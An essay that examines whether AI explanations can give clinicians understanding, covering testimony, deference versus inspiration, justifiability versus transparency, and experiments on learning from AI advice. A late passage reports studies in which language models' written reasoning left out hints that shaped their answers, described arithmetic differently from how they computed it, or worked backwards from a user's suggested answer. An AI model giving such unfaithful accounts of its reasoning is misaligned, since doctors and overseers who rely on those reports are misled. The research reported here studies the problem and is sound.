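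Treating the output as an instrument reading also leaves out something the doctor can do with an explanation. To use a thermometer, she compares a number with a chart. When she reads that drugs no longer remove the fluid, she can think about what the sentence means and see for herself that it would be a reason for dialysis. She can do this whether or not the sentence is testimony. Present AI systems do not seem to testify in the sense that requires a speaker to answer for what they say, but that does not settle whether these systems can help someone understand.

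### Passing on what one does not have

It is natural to think that nobody can give away what she does not have. Philosophers have stated this idea as a family of counter-closure principles. A closure principle traces knowledge forwards, from what a person knows to what she can deduce from it. A counter-closure principle traces it backwards, from what a person has learned to what her source must have had. Baggio discusses two that concern testimony:

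- *Knowledge.* If a hearer believes *p* solely on a speaker's testimony, and knows *p*, then the speaker knows *p*.
- *Understanding.* If a hearer's beliefs about a phenomenon rest solely on a speaker's testimony, and the hearer comes to understand the phenomenon, then the speaker understands it.

If the principle about understanding is true, and AI systems understand nothing about kidneys, the doctor cannot come to understand Mrs Brandt's treatment by relying on the system's output.

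Similar principles have failed for inference. In an example from Ted Warfield, a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 p.m., and infers that he is not late. It is actually 2:57. He knows that he is not late, although he inferred it from something false. According to Baggio, this is because if he discovered the error, he could fall back on a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58. By contrast, someone who wrongly believes that his classmate Nogot owns a Ford may infer that a classmate owns one. His conclusion is true because another classmate, Havit, owns a Ford, but he does not know it, and he has no nearby truth to fall back on.

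Stella is the standard counterexample to the principle about knowledge. For understanding, Baggio uses a case from Federica Malfatti. Lilith, a science teacher, studies the right sources and explains to her class how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Outside school, she denies that human activity contributes to the warming. Her pupils may well come to understand global warming, but according to Malfatti, Lilith understands only the *theory* of it, because she has not made the theory part of how she sees the world.

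Lilith is a poor stand-in for an AI system, though, because she has nearly all the abilities that make up understanding. She can explain global warming in her own words and work out what the theory implies for a new case. On Hills's account, she fails to understand it only because she does not believe the claim. Even if she can help her pupils, it does not follow that a source with none of these abilities could.

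Baggio's third case is closer to the question. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can say why. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into an imaginary system called HealthBot-X. The output suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the output, come to believe the diagnosis and confirm it. Baggio argues that the doctors gained a first, basic understanding of Tom's condition from a source that had none, and added to it when the test results came back.

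This is a convincing counterexample to the principle, but it also counts against part of Baggio's own conclusion, that the AI system itself produced the doctors' first understanding. Tom's partner read the same output and may have learned nothing from it except the name of a disease. The system supplied a hypothesis, but the doctors produced the understanding themselves, using what neurology they knew to connect the disorder with Tom's symptoms. The principle fails because it treats understanding as something that passes from speaker to hearer, whereas hearers have to construct it from what they hear and what they already know.

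Hearers always use some prior knowledge to make sense of an explanation. If that counts as a second source, the principle applies to almost nobody. This is a problem for anyone who defends the principle by saying that the doctors also used their training and so did not rely *solely* on the output.

### Being told and being shown

Landes and colleagues distinguish between deference and inspiration, which helps explain how a source without understanding can still help. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who takes his word for it (deference), or he can point to the window and let her look (inspiration). Either way, she learns that it is raining. If she later discovers that Rahij likes to play tricks on her, she has a reason to doubt that it was raining only if she relied on his word.

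A source of inspiration need not know what it is talking about. In another example, Rahij jokes whenever he meets Sonja, a biologist, in the corridor that she got the statistics in her new paper wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Landes and colleagues add that she could have found it after mishearing gibberish from a colleague's text-to-speech program. For the same reason, an AI system need not believe or mean anything to prompt a user to see something for herself.

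Inspiration cannot replace deference on questions people cannot check for themselves, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. A prompt must also seem worth following up. Sonja would normally laugh off Rahij's joke, but if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would go back and check. So trust still helps people decide where to put their effort. Suppose the doctor needs five minutes to think through each prompt from an AI system. If one prompt in five leads her to notice something, each discovery takes 25 minutes on average. If only one in fifty does, each discovery takes more than four hours, and she would be sensible to stop reading the prompts.

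### Designs for AI moral advisors

Landes and colleagues apply the distinction to artificial moral advisors. An "authority machine" gives users directives, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about, such as a question about why they might choose the pizza or an observation that their answers fit a known moral doctrine.

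Landes and colleagues sort other researchers' proposed advisors accordingly. An exhaustive advisor would make moral decisions on its own for people to follow, which makes it the purest form of authority machine. An auxiliary advisor works from values that the user enters or chooses at the start. It warns her about biases and recommends what fits those values. This gives her more to do, but Landes and colleagues think it still encourages deference. Once she has chosen the values, she may feel that her moral work is finished and that she already knows the reasons for each recommendation. Suppose she has ranked honesty above kindness and the advisor recommends telling a dying man's brother the truth. She can see that the recommendation fits her ranking, but nothing has prompted her to ask whether the ranking was right. They prefer the Socratic advisor proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers,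 which questions its users and leaves the conclusion to them.

The form of the output does not determine which kind of machine it is. "Are you sure you want the steak?" is a question, but most people would hear it as an instruction. A flat assertion that steak is the right choice because it brings the most pleasure might lead someone to examine a reason she had never put into words. Landes and colleagues conclude that a designer must also shape users' attitudes, so that they treat the output as worth considering but not as the last word. They are right, and this makes the designer's task hard, because a user who treats each Socratic question as a clue to the answer the designers had in mind is still deferring.

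Their main aim is to improve people's moral motivation, which is different from moral understanding. A person may clearly understand why she should visit a sick relative and still not want to go. The distinction between deference and inspiration is better supported as an account of how people come to understand.

### Explanations that leave little to do

Most explanations combine testimony with help in understanding. The specialist who says that drugs no longer shift Mrs Brandt's fluid is asking the doctor to take a fact on trust and inviting her to see why it matters. Kenneth Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* allows for this combination. It argues that testimony can be cooperative as well as deferential, and that people can gain moral understanding from the cooperative kind. Boyd thinks the problem with moral testimony is deference. If cooperation requires a speaker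 who shares the hearer's aim, a language model may not strictly qualify, but it might still provide much of what a cooperative speaker does.

Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to cooperation. In his example, Emily, an expert in ethics, tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. If Peter knows what intellectual property is and can connect it with stealing, he only needs to make sense of Emily's sentence to understand why plagiarism is wrong. Without that concept, he gains at most a piece of knowledge.

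Boyd distinguishes easy subjects from hard ones. Some explanations fall in between, because they are easy only for people with the right background, as when a philosophy student learns why nobody can know a falsehood. The sentence about Mrs Brandt's fluid is another example. It may be all the doctor needs but mean little to Mrs Brandt's nephew.

When a hearer comes to understand in this way, Croce gives the speaker some of the credit, because the speaker has to fit the breadth and depth of her explanation to the hearer. Emily would have to say more to a young child than to Peter.

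### When the explanation is itself taken on trust

A person can also accept an explanation on someone else's word. The doctor can believe that the fluid makes dialysis the right treatment only because the screen shows it. If she asks why fluid is a reason for dialysis, she can accept the next answer in the same way. After four answers she holds five beliefs on trust, the recommendation and four reasons, and she may not have seen how any of them supports another.

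Paulina Sliwa, who defends moral deference, would say that the doctor needs more knowledge. According to Croce, Sliwa holds that understanding why something is so consists in knowing enough about why it is so, including which other explanations are false. Since testimony can pass on knowledge, enough testimony can pass on understanding. Croce objects with a longer version of Emily's conversation. Emily tells Peter every reason people might give against plagiarism, and explains why it counts as theft although nobody loses an object. Peter believes all of it but still has no idea how the reasons support the conclusion. Similarly, a patient can know from her doctor that acid reflux worsens asthma, yet not follow the doctor's description of the mechanism.

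Croce's objection seems right, and it shows why a further answer cannot by itself end the regress. The regress ends when the hearer sees for herself that one thing supports another, which she can do without verifying every fact. The doctor can rely on a nurse for Mrs Brandt's weight and on a laboratory for her blood results, and she learned most of her physiology from teachers and textbooks. But to understand the decision, the doctor must see for herself that these facts would make dialysis the right treatment.

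A simple test follows from the example of the rain. Suppose the doctor learns that the language model often makes things up. She should now doubt that Mrs Brandt's fluid has stopped responding to drugs until she has checked the record. If she can also no longer see why such fluid would be a reason for dialysis, she had only taken the explanation on trust. If she can still see why, and can say what would change if the drugs worked a little, she has understood it. The explanation must also be true, but whether it describes how the tool reached its recommendation is a separate question.

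### Asking follow-up questions

A language model can answer the doctor's next question, which a printed explanation cannot. She still has to do the same things to understand, but being able to ask can make them much easier. If she does not see why the drugs have stopped working, she can ask and learn that they work by making the kidneys pass more salt and water, which kidneys as damaged as Mrs Brandt's can barely do. That may be the only background she was missing. She can then say what she thinks follows, perhaps that a patient with the same fluid whose kidneys still respond could wait, and ask whether she is right. When the answers fit her questions, the model does some of the tailoring that Croce expects of a good speaker.

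The same ability can mislead her. She might ask whether the real reason is Mrs Brandt's potassium, and a model that tends to agree with its users might confirm it and fluently explain how dialysis removes potassium. Each further question along that line could make the mistake more convincing. Even when the answers are true, she can accept them passively, however many questions she asks.

When the doctor objects, the model can produce a defence of its claim or withdraw it, which makes the exchange look more like a conversation with someone who takes responsibility for what she says. On Sparrow and Flenady's view this still isn't testimony, because nobody has made herself answerable for the claim. A specialist who gives the doctor a bad reason has to face her later, and may be more careful next time.

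The doctor gets the most from the model if she tries the case herself before she reads its answer. She could first write down what she would offer a patient with Mrs Brandt's fluid and Mr Hale's weak heart, and why. If the model's answer differs from hers, she may still be right, but she can look for a fact she missed or a step that does not follow. If she finds neither, she can take the case to a kidney specialist.

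## Explaining how a system decided and explaining why the decision is right

The language model's explanation of Mrs Brandt's dialysis mentions her fluid, but the tool may have relied on how often she had been in hospital. Many ethical guidelines for AI call for transparency, meaning access to how a system reached its output. Some philosophers think they should call for justifiability instead, because a doctor needs to understand why dialysis is right, and knowing how the software works rarely helps with that. Critics reply that a good reason for a decision can hide what actually produced it.

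### A system in two parts

In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu describe a medical system in which a deep-learning model makes a recommendation through a process nobody can follow. A separate model then writes a medical justification for the recommendation. A similar system already exists for bird photographs. When its main model classifies a bird as a Western Grebe, a second model generates the explanation that it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. The explanation connects the photograph with the features that distinguish grebes, in enough detail to show why the bird isn't a Laysan albatross.

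Supporters of this design, which they also call Justifiable AI, would train the justifying model on moral philosophy as well as medicine, so that its arguments cover what a patient values. They accept that the argument comes after the recommendation and may not match the way the main model reached it. But they hold that a justification needs to supply only normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and not the motivating reasons that lead someone to do it. The hungry judge had a poor motivating reason to acquit, for example, but the defendant's innocence was an excellent normative reason.

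Babic, Cohen and Savulescu say in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that appeal courts already assess human decisions in this way. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the ruling, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues want people to get justifications for AI decisions too, but think that humans should generally provide them, because facts about what most people prefer can't settle what is right and machines are not good at deciding between competing values. Their argument is a reason to be wary when an AI's justification ranks comfort above survival, but it matters less when the justification cites a fact that the doctor can check.

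### The Chemo case

Supporters of justifiability illustrate their view with a case called Chemo. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause appetite loss, nausea and mouth ulcers. Food is central to his culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating with his community. Palliative care, which aims to keep a patient comfortable, therefore suits him better. His doctor, Susan, thinks the extra time would be worth the side effects and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity.

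The recommendation is right, but Dave's ethnicity is only a proxy for the preferences and susceptibility to side effects that make it right. If Susan and Dave learned only that ethnicity had influenced the output, they might suspect prejudice, reject the recommendation and choose the treatment that is worse for him. A justification would instead mention the ulcers and the shared meals. It might give Susan no new facts, since she entered Dave's background in the notes herself, but it would draw her attention to something she had overlooked. She could also check the justification. If the system had only guessed from Dave's ethnic group that he cares about food, she could ask him whether he does.

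However, a doctor can sometimes get from a proxy to a reason. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who prefers one treatment until a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, finds that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had not considered, and changes her mind. Savulescu also co-wrote the proposal for a two-part system. The two positions are compatible because Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is one advantage to weigh against others, such as accuracy.

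Whether a proxy helps a doctor therefore depends on what she knows and whether she has time to follow it up. A proxy can also lead researchers to reasons that nobody had found. Lim and colleagues mention an AI system that predicted how patients would do after a cardiac arrest. Its predictions linked patients' creatinine levels with the results of a treatment in which a machine takes over from the heart and lungs. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should have the treatment. A model that writes justifications from existing medical knowledge could hardly have suggested this. Muralidharan and colleagues recognise this limit themselves. Lithium stabilises patients' moods although doctors poorly understand why, so a hospital that ignored every recommendation without a plausible medical justification would sometimes choose worse treatments.

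### When the doctor and the system disagree

Before Susan sees any reasons, she knows only that the system disagrees with her and has a better record. To see how much she can infer from this, suppose that a system and a doctor each choose between two options for the same 100 patients, that the system is right for 90 and the doctor for 80, and that their mistakes are independent. The 100 patients then divide as follows.

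| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of them, or 69%. A doctor who knows only that they disagree should therefore be much less confident in the system than its 90% record suggests, though still more confident in it than in herself. Rechecking her own reasoning may not help, since Susan does this and finds nothing wrong. A reason can help because it may show who is mistaken. Susan can see that she was mistaken if the text mentions the meals Dave would lose, or that the system was mistaken if the text relies on another patient's blood result.

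A doctor who always follows the system gets 90 patients right. If she settles disagreements by reading the reasons, she does better only if she gets more than 18 of the 26 disagreements right. Getting 21 right would bring her total to 93 patients. She needs a stronger reason to overrule a more accurate system. A system that is right 99% of the time would be right in about 96% of its disagreements with the same doctor. She should not overrule it because of a merely plausible-sounding argument, but she should if the patient's record shows a severe allergy to the recommended drug.

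A disagreement can also be settled without reasons. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three proposals: deferring to the system, overruling it and asking another doctor. On the figures above, a second doctor who is right 80% of the time would also settle about 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly without explaining anything, provided her mistakes are independent of the first doctor's. But a colleague with the same training as Susan might also consider mouth ulcers acceptable in exchange for a longer life.

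Pozzi and colleagues find all three proposals too simple, because both sides may be wrong or partly right. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The system has compared the patient with many similar patients, and the doctor has heard how much the patient fears bleeding after earlier bad experiences. Clinical guidelines don't give a definite answer, so nobody can count how often each side is right in such cases. Someone who sees both sets of reasons might consider an option neither side proposed, a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding.

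### Health spending as a proxy for need

A proxy can also cause systematic errors. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of medical need. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

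Supporters of justifiability point out that the algorithm may have predicted spending accurately and without bias. Knowing exactly how it did so would not show whether spending was the right thing to predict. If extra care should go to the patients who need it most, the algorithm's choices were often wrong. If it should go to those who would benefit most, and spending happens to correlate with benefit, its choices might have been right. Deciding between these standards requires a view about what makes an allocation correct, and no description of the algorithm includes one.

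This is a good argument that transparency is not enough, but the same example shows why people need it. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the fault because they knew that the algorithm predicted costs. Suppose a justifying model had written a paragraph about each patient the algorithm selected, citing facts such as diabetes or two recent hospital stays. Every paragraph might have been true and given a good reason for extra care, but readers still would not have learned that the algorithm had passed over equally ill patients.

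### Good reasons and a biased rule

The Bank Loan case is an objection based on this worry. Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The system recommends refusing him, with the justification that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain band. But it typically rejects similar white applicants only at scores of about 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, though the lower one would suit a bank willing to take more risk. A banker who sees one application at a time therefore finds each justification sensible and agrees with every recommendation.

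Supporters of justifiability reply that the bank should regularly compare its justifications. An auditor who found a threshold of 720 in Sam's file and 660 in other people's would see that the bank was treating similar applicants differently. They add that nobody can detect unfairness just by inspecting the system. Past injustice affects people's savings and wealth, so even an accurate prediction of repayment will tend to depend on race, or on something associated with it, such as an address. They accept that lending on this basis may still have unfair results.

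The audit works well when every justification states a threshold, but a model's justifications can cite other reasons. Suppose the justification for refusing Sam cites his credit score, while the one for approving a white applicant with the same score and income cites her ten years with one employer. Both statements are true and relevant, and they do not contradict each other. An auditor would have to compare the decisions, or resubmit Sam's application after changing only the details that indicate his race. If the refusal became an approval, the auditor would learn something about what the output depends on that she couldn't have learned from the justifications. She wouldn't need to examine the system's internal workings, but she would need information about how it behaves.

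In a variant of the case, a system's justifications always give 700 as the minimum score, but its real threshold for Indian applicants is 710. By chance, no Indian applicant has a score between the two. Supporters of justifiability argue that the bank's procedure is still fair, because the banker applies the stated standard to everyone and would notice if the system rejected an Indian applicant with a score of 705. This is plausible as long as the system keeps citing 700. If it cited the applicant's short employment history instead, the banker might well accept the rejection.

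Babic and colleagues allow a relevant exception to their comparison with appeal courts. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter to the appeal judge even if the trial judge's stated reasons were good, since he might have found equally good reasons for the other side if it had paid him.

### Convincing reasons for a wrong recommendation

The justifying model produces a justification for whatever the main model recommends, even when the recommendation is wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues expect trained doctors to recognise a bad medical justification, and would treat one as evidence that the main model has made a mistake. Other supporters add that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which a careful reader could find. They also think people are better at spotting other people's mistakes than their own, which is why journals use peer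 review.

The table of 100 patients shows how well the doctor has to judge the system's justifications. When she and the system disagree, she reads 18 justifications for right recommendations and 8 for wrong ones. Always following the system would give her 90 correct decisions. She adds one each time she rejects a wrong recommendation and loses one each time she rejects a right one. If she rejects 2 of the 8 and 1 of the 18, she makes 91 correct decisions. If she can't tell them apart and rejects half of each, she gains 4 and loses 9, which leaves 85. In the two cases where she and the system are both wrong, a fluent justification may make her more confident.

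Muralidharan and colleagues cite a pneumonia model by Rich Caruana and others as an example of a model going wrong. It rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records only because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, so using the prediction to give them milder treatment could have killed some of them. A justification that gave asthma as a reason for milder treatment would alarm any competent doctor. But a model trained to write plausible justifications might leave out the asthma and mention the patient's age and normal oxygen level. Nothing in that text would be false, and the doctor would have to notice what was missing. Asking for further reasons would not help her if she took those on trust as well. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output, would show that asthma had lowered the predicted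 risk.

### Whether knowledge requires the system's actual basis

Some philosophers think that opacity prevents doctors from knowing even that a recommendation is right. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system's estimate of the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. They hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but they argue that his belief could still easily be false from his perspective, because AI systems can malfunction, he cannot check the estimate, and a mistake would be serious.

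If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the doctor treating Mrs Brandt may not know that dialysis is right for her, since two years of good results do not rule out a fault this morning. But this standard seems too strict. Doctors also act on potassium results they cannot check, even when a mistake could be fatal, and most people would say these doctors know their patients' potassium levels. Schmidt and colleagues could reply that laboratory staff look out for implausible results, while perhaps nobody does this for the AI system.

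Even on the strict standard, the doctor may not need a faithful explanation. Suppose she reads that Mrs Brandt's fluid no longer responds to drugs, confirms this in the record and sees why it calls for dialysis. Her belief no longer depends on the tool, so it is safe from a fault in the tool. A sound justification that she can check may therefore give her knowledge as well as understanding, however the tool reached its recommendation.

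A hiring case gives a stronger reason for wanting to know the actual basis of the system's decision. A personnel manager counts a woman among his three best candidates, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Defenders of faithful explanations argue that he can't reasonably settle the disagreement without knowing which. If he follows a biased recommendation, he discriminates against her without being in a position to know it. He would at least become suspicious if he learned that her university, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily.

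Supporters of justifiability could answer, as they do about Dave, that suspicious-looking proxies sometimes lead to the right decision. That is true, and a good justification can help the manager decide whether she is one of the best candidates. But before he uses the system for the next vacancy, he also needs to know whether it marks down women like her, and the justification can't show him that. Whether it does also matters for any legal duty to explain its decisions.

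### How faithful current explanations are

Faithful explanations are hard to get. LIME, a widely used method, explains an opaque model's decisions one at a time. It builds a simple linear model that gives about the same results for the person being judged and for very similar people, then reports each feature's weight in that simple model. Babic and colleagues compare this to laying a straight line against a curve, since the line can match the curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

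Suppose a bank's model calculates the risk of default as *d*²/10 per cent for someone with debts of *d* thousand pounds. An applicant who owes £10,000 has a risk of 10%, and near that point each further £1,000 adds about 2 percentage points. This fairly describes how a small change in debt would affect his risk. If the bank applied that rate to someone who owes £30,000, it would predict a risk of 10 + 2 × 20 = 50%, but the model gives 90%.

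SHAP, another common method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. Babic and colleagues explain the rule with two people who share a taxi. If Alice orders it, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds $10 when he joins. If Bob orders it, the ride costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP averages what each feature adds to a prediction in the same way. Babic and colleagues regard the results of both methods as rationalisations, because neither reveals the structure of the model. This seems too harsh when an applicant wants to know what a small change in his debts would do, but it is a fair warning against taking such a result as a description of the whole system.

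Language models can describe their own reasoning in words, but the description can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

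Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a long, detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one. Developers have since replaced these models, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

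In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried. This was a false report of what happened inside the model, though it was a sound justification of the answer. A child who read it could learn to add other numbers, but would learn nothing about when the model's arithmetic was likely to fail.

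An explanation can also be neither faithful nor sound. The same researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, together with an answer suggested by the user. They found that the model had worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, although its written working looked like an independent check.

This kind of tracing comes closer to a faithful explanation than a model's own account does, but it is slow and incomplete. The researchers reported that it captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. Babic and colleagues still describe the inner workings of large general-purpose models as exceedingly difficult to explain. A faithful explanation may also point to something nobody can interpret. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which AI models detected patients'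 race from X-rays and other medical images. Trained professionals could not do this, and body build, age and tissue density did not explain how the models did it.

### Two kinds of generalisation

Suppose the doctor has both a justification of "offer dialysis" and the engineer's faithful explanation of how the system reached it. The justification cites Mrs Brandt's fluid, strength and wishes, while the explanation cites her blood results and hospital stays. They help the doctor with new cases in different ways.

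| New patient | What the justification helps her judge | What the faithful explanation helps her predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale, at a clinic without the tool | Whether his fluid, his heart and his wishes favour dialysis | What the tool would probably have recommended |
| A man with similar blood results and five hospital stays for a broken hip | Whether he needs dialysis | That the tool may recommend it because of the stays |
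| A woman who has just moved from abroad, with no earlier stays in her record | Whether she needs dialysis | That the tool may fail to recommend it |

A sound justification helps the doctor judge what is right for the next patient. It gives her the kind of reason she needs for the abilities Hills describes. A faithful explanation helps her predict what the system will do and so decide when to rely on it. Even someone who understood dialysis perfectly could not work out from that alone that a broken hip might affect the tool's output.

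If the tool relied on fluid, strength and wishes, a single explanation would help the doctor both judge Mr Hale's case and predict the tool's output for him. It doesn't, so she needs the engineer's report to know to be careful with the man who broke his hip. The tool may recommend dialysis for him, and the language model can then write a fluent paragraph about his blood results that doesn't mention the hip.

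## Experiments on what people learn from AI recommendations

To find out whether explanations make a doctor better at judging her next patient, researchers have to take the AI system away and give her new cases. An experiment that stops while the system is still on measures something else. Studies of AI advice report four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- accuracy with the AI, or how often a person decides correctly while she can see the system's advice;
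- reliance, or how often she goes along with the advice, including when it is wrong;
- felt understanding, or how well she thinks she has grasped the task;
- later unaided performance, or how often she decides correctly on new cases once the system is gone.

Suppose the dialysis tool is right about 95 patients in 100 and the doctor always follows it. Her accuracy with the AI is about 95% and her reliance is complete, but neither figure measures how she would do at the clinic. She may also feel that she understands a treatment when she has the reason wrong, as she did when she thought Mrs Brandt needed dialysis because of potassium. To test the ability she needs for Mr Hale, researchers have to see how she does later without the AI. Even that is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone can do well on new cases by applying a rule she has taken on trust.

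### Showing the explanation without the recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. The answer to each question depended on one fact about food, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each participant answered three different questions for each of eight facts, 24 in all, in random order. The first question about a fact measured what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned from that help.

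Each experiment compared a simulated AI system, the Meal Assistant, with two kinds of ordinary feedback. For some facts, participants found out only whether their answer was right. For others they also read a one-line explanation after answering. Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as a share of the improvement still possible, so someone who went from 50% to 60% correct scored 0.2.

In the first experiment, 251 people saw the Meal Assistant's recommendation and explanation together. Their immediate improvement was 0.34, compared with about 0.16 for facts without AI help. On the later question, however, their learning score was 0.21, not significantly different from the 0.19 they got from hearing only whether they were right. When the same explanations came as feedback after an answer, the learning score was 0.33.

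In another experiment, 221 people saw the explanation without the recommendation. They might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and then had to work out which meal this favoured. Their choices improved by 0.42 at the time, and their learning score was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for feedback alone. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with new participants, and all the significant differences appeared again. Most participants in the first experiment were volunteers and most in this one were paid workers, so it helps that the repeat used only volunteers. But they never compared the two designs in one experiment, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

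In a further experiment, 268 people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's and could then change their minds. They learned no more this way (0.12) than from feedback alone (0.16). Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these participants may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining it with what they knew. If so, a doctor who writes down "no dialysis" before she consults the language model may learn little unless she also compares its reasons with her own.

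The results fit the claim that a verdict about one case does not determine the verdict about the next. Learning that avocados are fatty helps someone judge other meals that contain them, while learning only that the first meal has more fat does not. But she may have accepted the fact about avocados on trust, without knowing why it is true, so success on later meals shows useful general knowledge and not necessarily understanding. The experiment was also very short, and the Meal Assistant was always right. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26), so giving only an explanation may not suit everyone.

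### Explaining why the obvious choice is wrong

An explanation may also teach little because it does not address what the person was thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62, rarely exercised and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The simulated AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed all the advantages of pilates, including that it is low intensity and that Natalie could do it indoors with a group. A contrastive explanation began with resistance training, the choice many people would make. It included only two points, that resistance training may build more muscle and that pilates does more for flexibility.

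Buçinca and colleagues trained a model to predict the popular choice, using other laypeople's answers. They then randomly assigned 628 American adults to five groups. Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, if any, and then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows four of the groups, with final scores adjusted for how well people did at the start.

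| Group | Correct with the AI | Followed wrong advice | Felt competence | Correct later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% (without help) | not applicable | lower | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | higher | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | higher | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 57% | 59% | lower | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the ordinary explanation. The difference was modest, at eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The groups with AI help were about equally accurate while they had it, so their accuracy during that period did not reveal the difference in learning.

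Learning more did not make participants more cautious. When the AI was wrong, they followed it nearly 60% of the time and answered correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help. Buçinca and colleagues had deliberately chosen wrong recommendations that laypeople were likely to pick anyway. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

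It is quite possible that ordinary explanations taught participants a little. Those who read them scored 39% afterwards, against 32% for the group without AI, though this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20%, and they do not mention doing the same in the group without AI. This may have made AI help look better than it was, but it matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

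An answer counted as correct in this task if it agreed with a model of one exercise specialist's preferences. Participants may have learned how she weighs flexibility against muscle, or just some facts about pilates. A contrastive explanation about Mr Hale could help his doctor in the same way if it began with the treatment she was inclined to offer. But this experiment tested online workers only once, and the gains may not last.

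### Teaching grandmasters without stating the reason

People with enough background may learn from examples with little explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They used each pattern, which they call a concept, to produce a set of chess puzzles.

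Four grandmasters first tried some of these puzzles alone. They then saw AlphaZero's move in each position, with the main lines of its calculation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal description of the concepts. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that one grandmaster went from finding AlphaZero's move in 0% of the puzzles to finding it in 42%. The others improved from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each saw 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so together they solved 13 of 52 beforehand and 24 of 52 afterwards.

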